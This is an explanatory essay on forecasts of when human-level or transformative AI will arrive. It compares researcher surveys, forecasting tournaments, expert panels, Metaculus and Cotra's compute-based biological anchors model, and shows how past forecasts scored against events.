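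Adamczewski examined both steps and found a flaw in the curve-fitting. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in the probabilities. That method counts fitting 95% instead of 90% as no worse than fitting 55% instead of 50%, and the resulting curve sometimes matches two points and misses the third. One respondent thought the event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined result, because errors in individual curves mattered little when so many were combined.

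The method of combining respondents' answers mattered much more. Averaging the years is useless, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for full automation it was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this, since no answer can exceed 100%, but the average barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

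The geometric mean of odds responds more strongly to such differences. It would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use it directly, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the result to the same extreme. He could cap the extreme answers, but then the result depended on where he set the cap. To reproduce the simple average, he had to treat everything below about 10% as 10% and everything above about 90% as 90%. Those caps discard a lot of information, since the survey asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

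He chose the median and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. The table compares his results with those he got using AI Impacts' method. His recalculated 50% date for full automation is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Question and method, 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
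| Full automation, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The average reaches 80% only in 2843 because some respondents give full automation almost no chance for centuries, which holds the average down long after most of the others are nearly certain. The median ignores how extreme those answers are, so its curve is steeper, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. The same survey therefore gives a 20% chance by 2031 using the average and by 2048 using the median. This difference matters to anyone worried about early arrival, because a 20% chance by 2031 calls for action now and the later date might not.

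Adamczewski offers 2073 only tentatively. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. He is moderately confident that the answers to the two questions should be combined. He found that the media had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the one for full automation, and a combined figure would leave less room for such selective reporting. This is a good reason to report both answers but a weaker reason to merge them, because if one group misunderstood its question, merging would only spread the error to the combined figure.

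His most useful recommendation is probably to show how much the respondents disagree. With the two questions combined, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost nobody. A larger sample would measure the average more precisely but would not reduce the disagreement. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

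### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The HLMI dates can't be scored for some time, but the first round also asked about 32 narrower tasks, some of which respondents expected AI to do within a few years. Patrick Levermore graded those forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). By Levermore's count, respondents had expected AI to be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and it could do ten. After a correction, the forecasts' Brier score was about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 one gets by answering 50% every time.

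Levermore also checked whether the forecasts were consistently too early or too late by lengthening or shortening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5. Both changes made the score worse, to 0.26 for the longer waits and 0.29 for the shorter ones. On these tasks, AI researchers were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic, a much better record than that of the famous predictions of the 1950s and 1960s.

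A score of 0.21 is still less impressive than it may appear. If AI had reached ten of 32 milestones, a forecaster who gave each a 30% chance would have scored about 0.22. That forecaster would have needed to know roughly how fast the field would move, as the respondents evidently did, but not which tasks were easier than others. The respondents seem to have been little better at distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones.

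The grading also required considerable judgement. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. Outsiders can only look for systems that someone has shown publicly, so some of the milestones that Levermore marked as unmet may already have been feasible. Levermore used only the few points that respondents had stated instead of fitting complete curves, which made some forecasts look more cautious than they were. A single advance in language models can also make several of the 32 milestones feasible at once, so they are not independent tests, and one surprise could have changed the score considerably.

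Even a perfect score over seven years would be only weak evidence that forecasts for the 2040s are reliable, because HLMI may depend on methods that nobody had thought of in 2016. AI experts have also done less well recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that they underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026, though by less than superforecasters and the public did.

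### Who answers

Most of the people whom AI Impacts invites do not reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that this might bias the results. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not worried about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did. The reader acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps to reduce the problem.

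The answers lean less towards worry than one would expect if mainly worried researchers had replied. In the 2023 round, 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, the same share preferred a slower pace, and 29% chose the current one. These results count against the idea that the sample consists mostly of people with a grievance against the technology, though they don't rule out a milder bias.

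The objection that worried people are more likely to reply also applies more to estimates of risk than to dates. Someone who isn't worried about AI may think human-level systems are a century away, or may expect them soon and look forward to them. So even if the objection is right, it is hard to say whether such a bias would make the dates too early or too late.

Nonresponse could in principle have a large effect on the results, because about 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at about 35% on average. If the researchers who did not reply would have given half that on average, the figure for everyone would be about 20%. There is no evidence of such a difference, but the survey's large sample does not rule one out. A survey of 500 people with a 90% response rate would be more trustworthy on this point than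 one of 2,778 people with a 15% response rate.

In the one large demographic difference that Grace and colleagues describe, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If such researchers were over-represented by 20 percentage points, the combined date would be only about two years too early. The same paper found that expanding the survey from two venues to six made no notable difference to the answers. Both effects are small compared with the effects of question wording.

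Some biases affect who is invited to a survey, so a higher response rate would not fix them. Sarma and colleagues warn that the tendency of optimists to enter the field may bias surveys. A newer bias probably works in the opposite direction. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are probably under-represented. These staff have seen unreleased systems, which gives them information that most academics lack, but they also have money and careers tied to rapid progress. Whether including more of them would make the survey more accurate depends on which of these influences their answers more.

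Each round of the survey also draws a new sample, so the forecast date may change partly because different people replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is less affected by this because it questions its members repeatedly.

A more recent poll suggests that some researchers' expectations have changed a lot since December 2024, though it is too small to be strong evidence. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much less demanding standard than HLMI. Sampling error alone could move the 22% by about eight points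 either way. Of the same respondents, 52% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who expected AGI within five years must also have expected a breakthrough in that time.

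## Forecasts that have been scored against events

Nobody can score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive yet, but forecasters have answered many narrower questions about AI, and the outcomes of some are now known. The most useful of these forecasts were collected by organisers who fixed the event and the deadline in advance and asked for numbers. Nearly all of them covered periods of less than four years, and they show the size and direction of the errors over that range.

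### A tournament just before ChatGPT

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and developments in related technologies. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and explained their reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody could grade the questions about the distant future in time to pay the winners, so the organisers graded them by "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

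Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of four AI tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
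| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On this question alone, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score, so the experts did better but still forecast poorly.

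These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by a factor of 30 or more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but even it did not clearly beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

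Participants in the tournament also forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

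The answers to a follow-up survey are a further reason to doubt the long-range numbers. The organisers defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, and superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070. When asked about the same growth by 2100, without any mention of AI, they gave 3%. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so at least some people in both groups had no settled view, as also seems true of respondents to the AI researcher surveys.

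### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more bullish than a typical AI researcher. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When forecasting began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
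|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
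| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time of the survey, and some people answered before the organisers updated the figures.

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. However, the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from their written explanations that many judged Cybench by how hard it looked instead of extending its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

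The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to reveal much about the forecasters' skill.

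Even in a year of rapid progress, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very rapid progress, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the tournament's error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. With data up to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. They were assessing their own forecasts, but the result does not favour them. The scenario underestimated revenue, however, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

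### From test scores to a date for AGI

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel, LEAP, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members answer new questions every month, and researchers can eventually score their answers against events. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a round in which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

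AI has already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed on 20 December, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the new score meant five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The advance was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2026 was still too low.

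An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours.

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This is a demanding standard for office work, but unlike HLMI it requires no physical skill.

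The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because these dates are conditional on that agreement, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts said. If the overall chance is 80% and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers isn't strictly valid.

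The date is also the year when most panellists agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year it appears. The institute used a panel vote so that someone could eventually grade the answer, but it had misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. In 2025, it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 23%. So should an expert who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after readers noticed the problem, but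 at least one respondent had also misread the question, and the institute could not correct the answers. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

If experts were five years out on a programming test, whether to trust their date of 2050 depends on how they reached it. If they assumed that AI would improve at a steady rate until it could do everything, a faster rate means an earlier date. But others may expect test scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away, because they think tests leave out most of what makes people useful at work. Epoch AI notes that this is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, so a high score on Cybench does not refute Erdil.

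Measures of real use are better evidence against such long timelines, and forecasters have underestimated some of these measures too. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

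The panel had already seen some of these surprises when it gave its AGI dates, so its 2050 median doesn't just reflect views from before the recent progress. Over the previous nine months, panellists had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The near-term misses are a good reason to take dates before 2040 more seriously than the panel's median suggests, but nobody has a sound way to calculate from them how many years earlier to expect AGI.

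### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have produced quite accurate forecasts.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders a much worse grade. By September it had judged five prominent predictions, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses included Amodei's about code, Musk's for the end of 2025, and Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the ledger deliberately selects the most publicized ones. Its verdict also differs from Todd's because it marks a prediction wrong once the deadline passes, whereas Todd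 considers how late the event was.

Todd's measure is more informative for correcting a forecast, but it may not apply to AGI. An event predicted in six months that happens in 18 is a year late, but the wait is three times as long as predicted. If company leaders are usually about a year too early, Amodei's forecast of two to three years until AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks becomes three to four years. If they underestimate every wait by a factor of three, it becomes six to nine. Their record on six-month claims cannot show which correction is right.

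Todd also graded his own forecasts. Of five he made formally for the LEAP panel, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. He identifies two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise by adding points. Low scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and a forecast of two more points after the first rise will soon be far too low.

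Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is fair for the groups and period he examined, but not for forecasts in general. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and the AI Digest forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. An early check of the 2016 researcher survey, reported in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that the experts had dated six milestones too early and six too late.

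### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. When Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters had predicted the 2025 score months before Todd made his forecast.

Those problems have known answers. Many people expected a much longer wait before AI solved a famous unsolved problem. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. LEAP's median expert in summer 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,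 top forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

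The forecasts all implied a chance of about one in twenty for what happened, despite their different dates. If a researcher's median was 2054 and the chance was the same every year, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was about 4%. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. The survey was therefore not much further out than the summer 2026 forecasts, even though its median was 28 years after the event.

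Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers see nothing here to explain. Success in one area of AI usually comes with success in others, so in their view one big mistake about the years from 2022 to 2026 may have affected many forecasts. Others suspect a lasting fault in the method. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. That works well for elections and wars, but in AI it may do worse than trusting a bold theory, such as the idea that more computing power reliably produces more ability.

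The timing of the misses favours the second explanation. The tournament's forecasters were surprised by progress after 2022, but a one-time surprise should not have led to later misses by people who had already seen that progress. LEAP's experts still expected far too little progress in late 2025, and top forecasters still gave 5% in the summer of 2026. The AI Digest forecasters did well on most benchmarks, so not everyone makes this error. It seems to affect people who expect progress to return to its older, slower pace.

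### Should a forecast drift?

If forecasters keep being surprised in the same direction, they should be able to notice and correct for it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 but feels sure that next year's models will persuade them to say 60%. They should say 60% now. If they think they are equally likely to say 30% or 50% next year, 40% is the right answer today. In general, a forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

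*p*(now) = expected value of *p*(later)

A good forecast can therefore change a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict in which direction.

The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not to median dates. Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest possible dates, and this alone pushes the median later, so a forecaster can honestly put AGI 20 years away every year. Only good news about AI progress can move the median earlier, so a long run of shifts earlier is more suspicious than a long run of shifts later.

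Metaculus defines AGI by lists of tests that a single system must pass, with an easier list for "weak" AGI and a harder one for "strong" AGI. According to Hadshar, the 2022 tournament's four tests fall between the two in difficulty. None of these lists requires a system to be able to do every job, so a system could pass Metaculus's tests and still fall well short of HLMI.

Between 31 October 2022 and mid-2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI moved from 2028 to 2027, and the median for strong AGI moved from 2040 to 2030. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the strong AGI date had moved later, to about November 2033. If that second-hand figure is right, the strong AGI forecast moved earlier, then later, then earlier again.

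These changes don't prove that Metaculus users were irrational, because the date didn't drift steadily in one direction. Someone who bet that the trend towards earlier dates would continue would have lost money when the date moved later. ChatGPT was also released just after the 2022 forecast, and a large revision was a reasonable response to that news. Still, a move of ten years in under four suggests that the 2022 forecast gave too little weight to fast progress.

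Other series are just as hard to interpret. The researcher survey's HLMI date moved earlier in all three rounds after the first, but three revisions that were equally likely to go either way would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo's group moved its median later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. These revisions show that forecasters were surprised, but there are too few of them to show that the forecasters should have anticipated the surprises.

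### From one year to several decades

Most research on forecasting skill concerns short periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This result doesn't show how well they can forecast 25 years ahead.

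Hardly anyone has scored forecasts that look decades ahead. The main exception is a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. By 2022, all of these forecasts could be checked against events.

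The specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. They had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092. Forecasts for more distant dates were less accurate on both subjects, but the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and their skill seems to last longer on subjects where they already show it in short-range forecasts.

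AI does not look like one of those subjects. Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but on average they still gave only about a 25% chance to outcomes that occurred less than three years later. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that seldom change, such as borders, to give their forecasters a fair chance. They warn that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

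They also checked how much the rankings depended on luck. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and they scored better because none happened. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, that single rare event would have reversed the order, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better). A ranking of AGI forecasters could depend just as heavily on one event, because AGI will arrive only once, if at all.

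People also had trouble extending their own forecasts to longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later figures by less than this formula requires. Many people who forecast AGI may make the same mistake, giving a reasonable chance for the next five years and too low a chance for the next 25. But the formula assumes the chance stays the same in every period, and nobody knows whether that is true of AGI.

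The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament data between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. Adopting the long-range views of the people with the best short-range record is therefore unlikely to avoid these problems, because the most accurate forecasters had no distinctive long-range view, at least about risk.

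AI forecasters may eventually provide better evidence. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that humans had always won. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment that would be impossible with people. Researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI, ask it to forecast those events and score the answers immediately. This could show how quickly accuracy declines over decades, but not whether AI can forecast AI progress. So far the best AI forecasters have underestimated that progress, as humans have.

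The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he does not, both groups will score below 0.01, which will be almost no evidence of which group understood AI better.

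## Models that derive a date from computing power

A modeller can estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and project how fast developers will acquire it. The modeller then calculates when they will have enough, rather than judging a date directly, as survey respondents and superforecasters mostly do. The best-known model of this kind is in Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which she wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She warned that many of its numbers were still changing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls Cotra's model the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

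### The biological anchors

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

Cotra began with the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that it does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and each passes on roughly one signal a second, so counting each signal as one operation gives a middle figure of 10¹⁵. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient and so would need 10¹⁶ operations a second to run.

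Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Nobody knew how much more, so Cotra made six guesses, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ or more | 20% |
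| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network needs feedback over hours or days | 10³³ or more | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network needs feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁶ or more | 15% |
| Genome | A network has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has units of information | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

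The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second multiplied by about a billion seconds. Cotra gave it little weight because it is only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. The evolution figure is 10⁵ operations a second for each animal, multiplied by 10²⁰ animals and 10¹⁶ seconds, on the assumption that nearly all animals are nematode worms.

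The neural-network anchors depend on the horizon, which is how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is short if a system can learn to write books by practising sentences, but long if it can only learn by finishing a whole book and having someone judge it, in which case each lesson takes much more computation. Training requires roughly 10³⁰ operations multiplied by the horizon in seconds.

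The other half of the model forecasts how much computation developers will be able to buy. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

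With those rounded figures, the cost of the 10³³ run falls to about $170 billion in 2040, when the budget reaches the same amount. Cotra put most of her probability on larger requirements, so her overall dates were later. Her model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

These are the chances that some developer could afford the training, whether or not anyone would have done it. Cotra thought the model would be too optimistic about the next few years, when developers might have the computing power but lack the data, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when someone would probably have found a different approach.

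### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her main reason was that she had required too much of a transformative AI. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including most scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build ones that could do the rest. This also made the short-horizon anchors more plausible. She had given weight to long horizons largely because she thought a transformative AI would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. An AI that writes code for machine-learning experiments doesn't need that ability, because it can learn from a huge amount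 of existing code and can often test quickly whether its own code works.

She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. Some evidence supported a later date. New research suggested that large networks needed more training data than her model allowed for, and companies had been slower than she expected to make money from language models.

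Cotra was unusually open about the social pressures on her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early. She was unsure how to correct for either pressure.

### How the inputs turned out

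Alexander finds that Cotra's inputs for the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation were both close, which means she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 14-fold gain and a 59,000-fold gain.

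Cotra had said that this was the input she had researched least. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early program, AlexNet, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative system, because researchers could not directly measure how close they were to it, so she chose a halving time of two to three years. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while methods for training the most advanced models could still improve a lot.

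Alexander concludes that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He relies on a recalculation of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which kept Cotra's basic approach but added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox (2025) did the recalculation in *Takeoff speeds update* and found that Davidson's model had assumed 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), while Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12-fold. Crox's changes moved the model's date for AI that could do all economically useful work from 2040 to about 2030.

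But only part of that shift came from faster growth. When Crox changed the growth rates alone, the date moved to late 2034. He also cut the computing power required by nearly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because he thought AI systems in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure he admits is hard to ground in evidence. Changing only the requirement moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. His average across scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035 is about 2030. The corrected forecast therefore still depends heavily on a guess about how much computing power is enough, which was the most doubtful part of Cotra's original model.

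### How much the requirement matters

How far a wrong requirement moves the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If growth is steady, the calculation is simple:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained each year

Raising the requirement a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, moves the date 15 years later if effective compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, but only five years later if it grows by 0.6. The table shows the delay for other growth rates and for the full range of Cotra's anchors, which span 17 orders of magnitude from a human lifetime to the whole of evolution.

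| Orders of magnitude gained each year | Yearly growth | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times larger | Gap between lowest and highest anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 15 years | 85 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 43 years |
| 0.6 | 4-fold | 5 years | 28 years |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 3 years | 17 years |

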